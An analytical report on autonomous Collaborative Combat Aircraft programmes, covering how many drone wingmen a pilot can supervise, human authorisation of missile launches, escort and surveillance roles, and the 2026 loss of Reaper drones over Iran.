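Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, change the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. Such fast updates would help crews respond to a new enemy tactic, but would leave pilots little time to learn how their wingmen's behaviour had changed. Surprises like the Valkyrie's rolls could become more common. If the Air Force sends the same update to the whole fleet at once, every aircraft could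 have the same error.

### The competition to supply the software

The Air Force has not announced a main supplier. In June 2026 it funded three of the six companies in its pool, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month competitive phases. After the first phase, it will review their progress and make a second round of awards.

The U.S. Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a useful combat capability and reflects operators' feedback. It can also buy licences from any of the six companies during the six-year agreement, so a company that loses the main contract could still sell licences.

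At the end of September, Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich said the Air Force was "getting close to our mission autonomy down select", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. A "down select" reduces the number of competitors. Helfrich may have meant the awards for the second phase, which would fit the timing if the first phase started with the June contracts and so ends in December 2026. The Air Force's deadline for naming the main supplier is still summer 2027.

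Anduril has a conflict of interest in this contest because it also builds one of the two jets, the Fury. Its engineers know the aircraft better than their rivals do, and they have to help install those rivals' software on it. General Atomics could face the same conflict, since it also belongs to the wider pool of six. A common standard reduces the advantage of building the airframe, but it can't prevent delays or poor cooperation, so the Air Force will need to watch for both.

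### The October 2026 flight

Fighter pilots directed other drones before they directed a CCA. In July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in a training scenario, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System*. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range that October.

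Crewed fighters also flew beside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026, but their pilots did not control the uncrewed jets. D'Urso (2026) writes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that by then Anduril had tested the control system in simulations and with the real computers connected to a simulation.

In early October 2026, a fighter pilot directed a CCA in flight for the first time, giving broad orders to a single YFQ-44A Fury from an F-22. The F-22 was a natural choice because the Air Force plans to pair it with CCAs first. The service is considering several other fighters for later. Shield AI said in November that its Hivemind software had executed the pilot's orders, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

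This test was important because it covered the whole path from cockpit to flight controls, using the actual fighter and uncrewed jet. But the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated tasks the Fury performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so outsiders cannot tell how difficult the orders were or how much was left to the software.

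The flight also did not test whether one pilot can direct several aircraft, because it used only one uncrewed jet. The pilot never had to choose which jet to deal with first, and no jet had to wait while the pilot helped another. The combat tasks were simulated, and the public accounts mention neither jamming nor any measurement of the pilot's workload. A pilot might therefore struggle to direct two Furies in combat even after directing one successfully on a test range.

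On 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCAs in a test of formation flying and tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not say how many CCAs took part or which models they were. Coordination among the jets could eventually reduce a pilot's workload, because the pilot could give the group one order and let the jets divide the task. However, the company described this test as separate from the F-22 flight, so it does not show that a fighter pilot has directed such a group.

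### Control from a cockpit, a larger aircraft or the ground

A CCA could be directed by a fighter pilot, by someone in a larger aircraft or command centre, or by a controller with troops on the ground. In a CSIS study comparing these options, Benjamin Jensen and three serving colonels argue that the best choice depends on whether a mission needs quick reactions to local events or close coordination across a wide area.

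They favour control from the cockpit for offensive air combat, and suggest giving pilots ready-made missions to assign quickly, since nobody can write a detailed plan during a dogfight. In one of their examples, two F-35s fly with four CCAs each and meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back and regroup. A distant commander would first have to learn about the problem, and might act too late.

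When ships, ground-based launchers and fighters defend a large area against missiles and aircraft, several of them may be able to shoot at the same incoming missile. Someone has to coordinate them so that they don't all fire at that missile while another gets through. A CSIS paper proposes giving this job to an air defence commander on the ground or in an AWACS, a large aircraft that carries a powerful radar and a crew of controllers. An AWACS has more people and bigger displays than a fighter, and its controllers don't have to fly the aircraft.

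The authors also prefer a command centre to direct most attacks on supply lines, which planners coordinate well in advance. They imagine CCAs protecting a salvo of cruise missiles from enemy fighters, with no crewed fighter involved. They make an exception when aircraft have to search for moving targets, because the crew of an F-15 or F-35 with ten CCAs could respond as soon as one of the CCAs found a target.

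The case for having a ground controller direct the aircraft is strongest in close air support, which means attacking enemy forces near friendly troops, because the controller knows where those troops are and what their commander is trying to do. A CSIS paper compares the controller's position to "a kind of cockpit" and suggests that such controllers could take over collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) directly. They would have to learn another system and keep it working while under fire.

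All these recommendations come from invented campaigns. The analysis included no trial in which people controlled CCAs from different places, and its examples assume that one crew can direct four or even ten jets, so it is more useful for identifying which missions need quick local decisions than for settling how many aircraft a person can manage.

Distance also weakens the link. With the same radio and antennas, a signal from 200 miles away arrives a hundred times weaker than one from 20 miles, because its strength falls with the square of the distance. A nearby fighter's signal is therefore harder to jam than one from an AWACS far behind it. Satellites and relay aircraft can extend a command centre's reach, but they give the enemy more connections to attack.

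The Air Force is developing ways to control CCAs from the ground as well as from the cockpit. In August 2026 it completed its first evaluations of portable command stations, testing how easily crews could move them and adapt their software in a simulated austere setting, according to Air Force Materiel Command. A small station that moves often is harder to find and hit than a permanent command centre.

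Control can also pass from one person to another during a mission. In an example from CSIS, a command centre takes CCAs away from a group of F-35s to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. This may help the wider force, but it puts the F-35 pilots at greater risk and forces them to change their plans. The software must also accept orders from only one person at a time for a given task. If the pilot orders a jet to turn east while the command centre orders it west, the software needs a clear rule for which order to follow.

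### Calculating how many aircraft a person can direct

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can direct without their performance suffering. A common formula is:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

FO is the fan-out. NT, or neglect time, is how long an aircraft can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT, or interaction time, is how long the person spends on an aircraft when it needs attention. WT, or wait time, is how long the aircraft waits for that attention.

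Suppose an aircraft can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of a person's time. While it works, the person can attend to three others for 30 seconds each, so one person can direct four aircraft (90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4). If each aircraft also waits 15 seconds for help, the number drops to three (90 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 3).

The idea came from research on ground robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the basic measure, fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can direct at once. It depends on the share of the person's time that each robot demands, so a robot that takes up a quarter of that time gives a fan-out of four. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Jacob Crandall, Goodrich, Olsen and a colleague developed a way to measure how long a robot could be left alone,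 by giving people a second task to do at the same time.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the prediction of how many aircraft one person can control. An aircraft may wait while the person deals with another one, while the person works out what to do, or because the person has lost track of events and has not noticed that it needs help. Including these delays cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent in their simulation, and losing track of events caused the most delay.

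The formula assumes that the person has nothing else to do, which is reasonable for a controller in a command centre but not for a fighter pilot. A rough correction is to multiply the result by the share of time the pilot can spare. In the example with waiting, a pilot who can give half their time to the uncrewed jets can manage one and a half, which in practice means one.

The table shows how long each jet would have to work alone for one person to direct two, four or ten of them, again assuming 30 seconds of attention and 15 seconds of waiting.

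| Jets directed | Time alone needed if the person does nothing else | Time alone needed if half the person's time is free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 seconds | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 4 | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 5 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 6 minutes 45 seconds | 14 minutes 15 seconds |

Two CCAs per fighter, the ratio behind the Air Force's original goal of 1,000 CCAs, looks manageable on these figures. The ten aircraft in the CSIS example would need to operate without supervision for almost 15 minutes at a time. That might be realistic on a long patrol, but in air combat the situation can change a great deal in that time.

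The inputs are invented, and real ones would vary during a mission. The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for the busiest moments. If an enemy fires several missiles at a formation, every jet may need a decision at once. An average fan-out of four could easily fall to two during such an attack.

Better autonomy lets a jet work alone for longer, but it can also increase the waiting time. A pilot who has not looked at a jet for ten minutes needs longer to work out where it is, what it has found and why it changed course. Even in Cummings and Mitchell's highly automated system, where people stepped in only for exceptions, a similar loss of awareness reduced the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 per cent.

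Designers can also let the pilot give one order to a group, which takes much less time than giving four orders to four jets. Group orders are how one person can supervise a hundred small robots. The time saving disappears if each jet then sends its own request for permission to attack. Several requests arriving together would also leave the pilot only seconds for each, which raises doubts about whether the approvals are meaningful.

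### What experiments have found

The closest experiment with military personnel used simulated missiles that could change targets in flight. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 members of the US Navy supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them to urgent new targets while doing other work. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and understood less of what was happening. The results also suggested that performance suffers once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

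Twelve is many more than the two or four jets that planners imagine for a fighter pilot, but the missiles needed little supervision between changes of target. The participants sat at a pair of screens and did not have to fly an aircraft, turn hard or worry about being shot down. The 70 per cent threshold may be more useful for CCA than the missile count, since a pilot in combat could be close to it before giving an uncrewed jet a single order.

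These experiments are almost twenty years old. Today's mission software can do far more by itself, so one person could probably direct more aircraft on a calm mission than the experiments found. People's attention has not improved in the same way, so there is less reason to expect them to stop losing track. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, still list managing workload and setting the right level of trust among the field's main challenges.

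Few results have been published on fighter pilots directing several CCAs. The July 2025 flights showed that a pilot can control two drones in a training scenario, but the public account does not include how well the pilots flew or how many requests they missed. The flights used an F-16C, which usually has one seat, and an F-15E, which has a second crew member who could direct the drones while the pilot flies. Results from one may not apply to the other, or to the single-seat F-22 that will direct CCAs first.

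The CSIS paper recommends that the Air Force test different cockpit controls at Red Flag, its large combat training exercise, arguing that only realistic stress will reveal what pilots can handle. A good trial would have the same pilots fly similar missions with one, two and four uncrewed jets, with and without jamming. It would need to record how well the pilots flew their own aircraft as well as what the uncrewed jets achieved, since a pilot could direct four jets successfully and still miss an enemy fighter approaching from behind.

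## Escort drones that fight beside crewed fighters

An escort drone does the work that would put a fighter's crew in the most danger. Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) argues that drones will support fighter pilots in this way long before they replace them. In tests, escorts have launched missiles and, in two cases, destroyed real target drones. The tests provide much less evidence of how an escort would behave as a teammate in combat, when the fighter's crew is busy and the enemy is trying to deceive both the crew and the drone.

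### What an escort does

The US Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to extend a fighter's view, carry missiles, act as decoys and go first into areas too dangerous for a crew, according to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026).

Any aircraft that switches on its radar reveals its position, because an enemy can pick up the signal from further away than the radar can detect the enemy. An escort 30 miles ahead can use its radar while the fighter behind keeps its own switched off. The pilot sees about 30 miles further, and an enemy who traces the signal finds the drone. In Australia's 2025 trials, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, sent two MQ-28A Ghost Bats ahead to protect it during a mission against a simulated target, according to The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail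 AEW&C Aircraft* (2025). Janes reports that the trials covered the first four steps of an attack: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it and targeting it.

Extra missiles are useful because a stealth fighter can carry only what fits in its internal bays. A pilot who has fired them all could still use an escort's weapons. The escort does not need a good radar if another aircraft can send it the target's location, so designers can save money on sensors. However, the escort then depends on the data link to find its target as well as to get permission to fire.

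A jammer hides aircraft from an enemy radar by transmitting noise or false signals. Its signal is 16 times stronger from 25 miles away than from 100. Flying that close is dangerous, and a jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits, so the job suits an aircraft with no crew. The US Marine Corps has been exploring using XQ-58A Valkyries as jammers alongside F-35s, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025). The Corps is now developing an operational version, the MQ-58. In 45eNord.ca's *Les drones quarterback F-35 sont considérés comme une passerelle vers le chasseur* (2026), a Marine colonel calls the F-35 the "quarterback" of such drones.

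DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* argues that commanders should rate the readiness of an escort drone's data. It gives the example of future jammers with software that would work out its own response to each enemy signal. A jammer with outdated information about enemy radars could fly perfectly and still fail to protect the aircraft it escorts.

A decoy has to draw enemy fire. Every missile fired at the drone is one fewer for the pilot to avoid, and the launch may reveal where the enemy is. But a stealthy escort barely shows up on radar and so attracts no missiles. It would need a way to look like a fighter when the pilot needs a decoy. Using a CCA as a decoy is also expensive.

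Escorts could also protect aircraft other than fighters. Colonel Derek Brannon, who directed the group that plans the future of Marine Corps aviation, described CCAs that could cover an assault force on its way into a defended landing zone without relying on crewed fighters. With no fighter pilot nearby, the escorts would have to handle more of the air battle themselves.

### One engagement, step by step

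The best-documented engagement by an escort took place over the Woomera range in South Australia on 8 December 2025. According to Boeing (2025), a Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat, and the Super Hornet joined it in formation.

The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The Ghost Bat moved into position and received authorisation from the E-7A. It then fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range, and destroyed the target. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the human input was four commands. That figure probably includes only orders to the drone, since the Super Hornet's crew also had work to do.

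According to Boeing, the Ghost Bat changed position before it had permission to fire. Software can take steps like this before a person approves a shot because the drone can move back. The table shows how people and machines could divide the tasks in an engagement if a person has to approve every shot.

| Step | What the machines do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search with their sensors and combine the results into one track | Where to search |
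| Identify | Compare the track with known aircraft and check for friendly signals | Whether it is an enemy |
| Assign | Work out which aircraft has the best position, fuel and weapons | Which aircraft should attack |
| Authorise | Send the request and wait | Whether to approve the attack |
| Fire | Manoeuvre, prepare the missile and release it | Whether to cancel before release |
| Assess | Check whether the target is still there and report back | Whether to attack again |

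The worst mistakes could come in identifying targets. The software can measure a target's speed, height and radar reflection, but a friendly fighter with a broken radio may look much like an enemy. The pilot may have information the drone lacks, such as word that a damaged aircraft is returning by an unplanned route.

The pilot has little time to identify a target, assign an aircraft and authorise the attack. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 500 knots close the distance at 1,000 knots, or one nautical mile every 3.6 seconds. If an escort detects an enemy 60 nautical miles away and the pilot wants to fire by the time it is 30 miles away, the pilot has 108 seconds for all three steps. A pilot who spends 30 seconds on each target can deal with three targets in that time.

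Assessing whether a target has been hit is also hard, because one that vanishes from radar may have dived behind a hill. If the escort is too quick to report a kill, the pilot could turn towards an enemy that is still armed, but if it is too cautious, the formation wastes missiles on targets already destroyed.

### What the missile tests showed

Four escort designs have fired air-to-air missiles in tests that their developers or air forces have announced.

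| Date | Aircraft | Missile | Target | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | Kizilelma (Turkey) | Gökdoğan, from the wing | Real jet-powered drone, hit | Not stated |
| 8 December 2025 | MQ-28A Ghost Bat (Australia) | AIM-120, from an external pylon | Real jet-powered drone, destroyed | Operator aboard the E-7A |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A Fury (US) | AIM-120, from under the wing | Digital | A human operator under programme rules, but not identified |
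| November 2026 | YFQ-42A Vengeance (US) | AIM-120, from an internal bay | Digital | A human operator under programme rules, but not identified |

The Kizilelma found and tracked the target with its own radar, according to Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025). Five F-16s flew in formation with it, which the company called a demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. But the company says the F-16s carried senior officers and executives who watched the shot, and it mentions no role for the jets in finding the target. Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kizilelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025) reports Baykar's claim that the aircraft used the missile "independently" against a target outside the operator's line of sight. This claim does not make clear whether a person approved the launch.

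The Australian test demonstrated teamwork better but provided less evidence about the drone's own sensors. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* notes that photographs from the trial did not show the infrared sensor seen on other Ghost Bats. TurDef's *Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Test Raises Key Autonomy Questions* argues that the evidence points to a demonstration of procedure rather than an interception the drone could have carried out with its own sensors. This is a fair point about the Ghost Bat alone, but a wingman that can attack using a fighter's sensors is useful even if it can't find the target itself. TurDef, a Turkish outlet, also treats the missile's release and impact as unproven, while the Australian Department of Defence (2025) says the missile destroyed the target.

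The American tests used digital targets, which exist only as data, so the missiles had nothing physical to hit. The tests could show that the missile left the aircraft safely and that the jet and missile exchanged data correctly. Before the July launch, the Air Force conducted flights with inert missiles and then with simulated firing commands. In the November launch, the Vengeance also had to release its missile from an internal bay. General Atomics says an internal bay improves the jet's stealth and aerodynamics and helps protect its structure, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

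DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the official statement on the July test, promises that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. But it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's major weapons programmes, as saying that the jets can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two claims are consistent if the pilot approves a particular attack and the software handles the launch. The statement does not specify how long an approval would last, or how much the situation could change before the pilot had to approve the attack again.

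Firing a missile also takes work on the ground. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped arm the Ghost Bat, said the team had to develop a new way to lift the missile because the drone sits much lower than a Super Hornet. He also had to get used to doing checks without a pilot in the cockpit. In a July 2026 exercise, American crews practised servicing, refuelling, loading and relaunching Furies from dispersed sites, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The crews used inert missiles, and the Furies flew simulated missions alongside crewed aircraft.

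### The X-62A and the limits of dogfighting

Before CCAs flew, the best-known evidence for AI in air combat came from dogfights. Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, pitted software against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The software won every round, partly because it could aim the gun accurately from angles that seemed impossible. In 2024 the Air Force announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16.

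Dogfighting skill is weak evidence that a drone can do an escort's main work, because most of that work comes before a dogfight. By the time two aircraft are turning tightly around each other, somebody has already detected the enemy, identified it and decided who should attack. A dogfight between two aircraft also involves no teammates, and the software never has to leave a target for someone else, save a missile for later or stay out of another pilot's line of fire. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ in 2024 that its AI fighter pilot won 99.9 per cent of its engagements, but even if that is accurate, a win rate does not measure any of these skills.

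TWZ reports that the X-62A and its opponent exchanged data throughout the fight, which an enemy would not do, so the X-62A's software did not have to find the other jet with sensors alone.

Caitlin Lee, Jesse Breau and Keeley Erhardt argue in Aerospace America that DARPA's underlying goal in the dogfights was to learn what would make pilots trust an AI wingman. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the US Air Force Warfare Center, has since named the X-62A among the projects meant to build that trust.

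Flying hard near another person is a demanding test of whether software respects safety limits, so the dogfights are useful even if they are a poor model of modern air combat. The shared data is also less of a weakness if the aim is to learn about wingmen, since friendly aircraft would normally share their positions. But the test shows little about whether the software would stay safe when jamming cuts the link, or when a friendly aircraft outside the network flies through the formation.

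### Flying safely beside people

Avoiding collisions was still a basic problem in 2025. Brannon said the Marines had "a lot to learn" about flying a drone next to an F-35 without a collision. Engineers have spent decades developing systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, but TWZ notes that much of this work is for controlled airspace. A fighter formation changes shape constantly, and its members may turn hard without warning.

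People other than the pilots directing the drones also need to trust them. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who leads the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, gave the example of a mission with 150 aircraft, each with its own block of airspace. Everyone has to believe that the drones will stay in their blocks, including on the way home. Jensen and Epperson spoke on a February 2026 panel, published as AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026).

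Two months later, a YFQ-42A had an accident on take-off and General Atomics paused its flights. The U.S. Air Force briefing on the programme lists "risk tolerant flight test" among its methods and notes that experimentation continued despite a mishap. Accepting accidents can speed up testing, but it makes less sense once people are flying nearby.

Avoiding a collision is only the minimum. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, proposed measuring whether an autonomous wingman also flies in a way that pilots find natural and comfortable. Their three measures of naturalness share one formula:

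Mₙ = (1 ÷ T) × the sum over the flight of (the nth derivative of position)²

T is the length of the flight. The formula uses velocity when n = 1, acceleration when n = 2, and jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, when n = 3. The results would then be compared with thresholds based on human pilots of the same type of aircraft. The two measures of comfort are the smallest distance between the drone and the person, and the number of risky moments. A moment counts as risky if the aircraft are within a critical distance, initially half a nautical mile, or are closing fast enough to meet within a set time.

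The velocity measure is a weak guide to smoothness. A jet flying steadily at 250 metres per second scores 62,500. One that spends half its time at 200 and half at 300 would be much harder to fly beside, but it scores 65,000, only 4 per cent more. The acceleration and jerk measures should reflect the difference. The half-mile threshold is too sensitive. Fighters often fly closer than that on purpose, so it would count ordinary close formation as a continuous risk.

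Smooth flying can also be the wrong choice. An escort dodging a missile should turn abruptly, and the Valkyrie's rolls in the 2023 test would probably have scored badly for smoothness even though they helped its sensors. A useful standard would have to account for the purpose of each maneuver.

Dantas and colleagues proposed testing the measures with military pilots in a simulator. The pilots would patrol with an autonomous wingman to defend a fixed point, then fill in questionnaires about how natural and comfortable its flying seemed. The researchers would check whether the answers matched the wingman's scores on the measures. The 2024 paper reports no results from such a test, so it does not show that pilots would agree with the scores or fight better beside a high-scoring wingman.

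### Following a leader who is busy or lost

A human wingman who sees the leader turn sharply can often guess why. The leader might be dodging a missile, chasing an enemy or making room for another aircraft, and each calls for a different response. A drone programmed to treat every turn as a change of route could follow the leader into danger or get in the way.

The Air Force has the pilot give short orders to reduce the need for guessing. Helfrich told the AFA panel that pilots testing the controls at first wanted to see everything and direct every action. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and began giving orders more like plays in a team sport. Helfrich said the software had also behaved as expected in real flights, though engineers were still learning how to account for wind.

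This is encouraging for the pilot's workload, which Jensen said was still "quite high". But after hundreds of normal runs, pilots may stop checking and could then miss a mistake in a situation that the simulator never included.

After a flight, pilots normally discuss mistakes by asking each other why they acted as they did. Jensen's unit found that having engineers search through code during this discussion did not work, and Jensen would like a large language model to explain the drone's decisions instead. Its explanations would be easier to follow but could be convincing and still wrong, so pilots would need to check them against the aircraft's recorded data.

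Designing an escort around one leader may also be a mistake. Epperson warned against treating a CCA as a "welded wingman" that replaces a crewed jet in a traditional formation. Jensen expects dozens of people to interact with the same aircraft in a day. A drone that has learned one pilot's habits could misread the next pilot, so orders and responses have to mean the same thing to everyone.

A US Navy test in December 2025 shows how escort drones might support a busy leader. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a virtual F/A-18 directed two real target drones, flown by Shield AI's software, to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded as tasked, without the leader having to steer them. Because the leader's aircraft and the enemies were simulated, the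 test put little pressure on a real pilot.

None of the published tests covers what happens if the leader is shot down. At first the drone may not be able to tell this apart from jamming, because the messages stop in both cases. A sensible plan would name a successor before take-off, such as another pilot or the crew of a radar aircraft, and have the drone send that person a request to take control. Until someone accepted, the drone could follow its lost-link plan, but under the Air Force's rule it would not be allowed to fire.

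If two pilots are each directing two drones and one pilot is shot down, handing over that pilot's drones would leave the other directing four in the middle of an attack. Sending some of the drones home instead might help the surviving pilot more.

### Emerald Flag

The next test of this teamwork is Emerald Flag, an Air Force exercise in Florida in December 2026. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two Vengeances and two Furies had flown there from Nevada. The trip was about 1,785 miles (1,550 nautical miles), and the jets cannot refuel in flight. If they flew nonstop, they covered more than twice the 700 nautical miles often quoted as their minimum operating range, though that figure may allow for a return journey or time in combat.

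Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that this would be the first time CCAs carried out every step of an engagement live. The CCAs will join older and newer crewed fighters on a mission against enemy aircraft. La Opinión reports that the plan starts with finding and identifying simulated threats and ends with a pilot or other authorised operator assigning the attack. Bartlett said the CCA part would be "small" and that building trust mattered as much as checking whether the radio and the targeting button worked.

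The Ghost Bat was the first of these escort drones to join a large exercise, Valiant Shield, in the Pacific earlier in 2026. It flew with an American F-15EX, but TWZ's *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots* says it is unclear whether any crewed aircraft gave it orders.

The Air Force had not announced any results from Emerald Flag by 5 December. It told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss the test plans beforehand and would provide only "limited details" afterwards. To judge the teamwork, outsiders would need to know how many drones each pilot directed, how often the pilots had to correct them and whether anyone jammed the links.

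## Surveillance drones

An escort can attack only what a sensor has already found. A separate aircraft, which may be unarmed, often searches for targets on the ground or at sea. Some surveillance drones patrol for a day at a time in airspace where they are unlikely to be shot at, while others make short flights inside an enemy's air defences. Both kinds must pick out a few important objects among thousands of ordinary ones. Because the important objects are so rare, software that scores very well in tests can still be wrong about most of the objects it reports.

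### Long patrols and short scouting flights

A patrol aircraft needs endurance above all. The Reaper can fly for more than 27 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*, and carries cameras, a radar that works through smoke and bad weather, and equipment that picks up electronic signals. If the patrol area is four hours from base, a 27-hour flight leaves 19 hours to watch it, so nine flights can cover a whole week. An aircraft with ten hours' endurance could watch for only two hours per flight and would need 84 flights.

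In safe airspace, stealth adds cost to a surveillance drone for little benefit. Autonomy mostly saves labour there, because the data link usually works and people on the ground can examine the images themselves.

Manufacturers want long-endurance drones to take over some work from crewed radar aircraft. In 2026 General Atomics and Saab tested an early-warning radar on an MQ-9B, and the radar tracked fighters, commercial aircraft and ships at the same time, according to Airforce Technology's *GA-ASI and Saab test airborne early warning system aboard MQ-9B*. The radar would reveal the drone's position, so the drone would have to stay well away from enemy missiles.

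A drone that scouts inside air defences may need only an hour over its search area, but it has to survive that hour or be cheap enough to lose. It also needs more autonomy than a patrol aircraft, because the enemy will probably jam its link and its own transmissions could reveal its position. Its software has to recognise a target without help and decide whether to risk a transmission to report it.

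### How the United States lost 51 Reapers

The Reaper suits long patrols in safe airspace, but in 2026 the United States flew it within reach of Iranian missiles. By early December, the United States had lost 51 Reapers and 18 Gray Eagles, a smaller Army drone, in the war, according to *Iran war costs US 69 military drones since February, NYT reports* (2026). Eight of the 69 went down in November. iDNES.cz's *Írán dál útočí v Hormuzském průlivu. Pentagon stahuje drony odjinud* reports that the Pentagon is bringing in replacements from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. This leaves fewer drones to patrol those regions.

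Reaper losses seem to have slowed, from about four a week in the first six weeks to less than one a week since August. According to news reports, 24 had been lost by 9 April, at least 45 by mid-August and 51 by early December. But different officials supplied the counts, and the Pentagon has not published the number of flights, so the slowdown may only mean that Reapers are flying less over dangerous areas.

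The fleet is probably smaller than the 135 aircraft that officials and reporters still quote, a figure from May. The Air Force had about 165 before the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), and none of the 51 losses reported by August came from the Marine Corps. That would leave the Air Force with about 114, unless it has since acquired more. Its own minimum is 189. General Atomics stopped making this version of the Reaper in 2025, so the Air Force has been trying to buy existing airframes, according to Defense News' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026).

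Reapers are easy targets because they fly slowly and often low. Yemen's Houthi movement shot down seven in spring 2025, and the Air Force has lost another 12 in accidents since 2021, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*. In one of those accidents, a propeller came off over the Mediterranean.

A US official told The Washington Post that some of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their data links failed, but did not say how many. That account appears to conflict with General Atomics' view, presented in Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, that jamming a Reaper's satellite link would stop people from watching through its sensors but would not bring it down. Both could be true if something else failed along with the link, or if the aircraft could not get home by itself.

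The losses hastened the search for cheaper drones. In a notice to industry opening the competition for the Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), the Pentagon called the military's reliance on small numbers of aircraft costing over $30 million "unsustainable", according to Military Times' *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). The Pentagon argued that keeping many MMAs in the air would force an enemy to use up expensive missiles faster than factories could replace them.

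However, most of the price of a fully equipped Reaper is for its sensors and other equipment, so putting the same equipment on the MMA's $10 million airframe would save only about $6 million out of $50 million. The Air Force could fit simpler sensors, or put the radar on one aircraft and the best camera on another, but each drone would then be less capable by itself. How survivable the MMA should be is still a key question for the programme, according to Defense Daily's *Degree Of Survivability Key Question For DIU/USAF MMA Program*.

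### Planning the search and pointing the sensors

Before take-off, planners decide where a drone should search and what it should search for. The area it can search in an hour is its speed multiplied by the width of the strip its sensor covers, so a drone flying at 200 knots with a strip five nautical miles wide can search 1,000 square nautical miles an hour. A wider strip lets the drone cover an area sooner but shows each object in less detail, so planners have to balance area against detail.

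Suppose a camera's picture is 4,000 pixels across. If it covers a strip four kilometres wide, each pixel represents a metre and a 12-metre missile launcher is 12 pixels long. That may be enough to detect a vehicle, but probably not to tell a launcher from a lorry. If the camera zooms in to a strip 400 metres wide, the launcher is 120 pixels long, but the search takes ten times as many passes.

Mission autonomy software can avoid this by searching with the wide view and zooming in only when it detects something. Automatic target recognition software detects objects and classifies them by type. In a July 2025 flight test, Lockheed Martin (2025) used it to classify objects at sea in radar images and to redirect the radar based on what it found. All processing ran on a small computer in the field, without a ground station. The company gave no accuracy figures.

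Ships broadcast their identity by radio, which can also help with classification. General Atomics expects its drones to compare the broadcast with the ship's appearance. A vessel that is broadcasting as a trawler but looks like a naval surveillance ship would be worth reporting. The mismatch could also come from an out-of-date database, so it is a reason to look again.

### Why most alarms can be false

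In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. Its software finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles.

Correct alarms: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5

False alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

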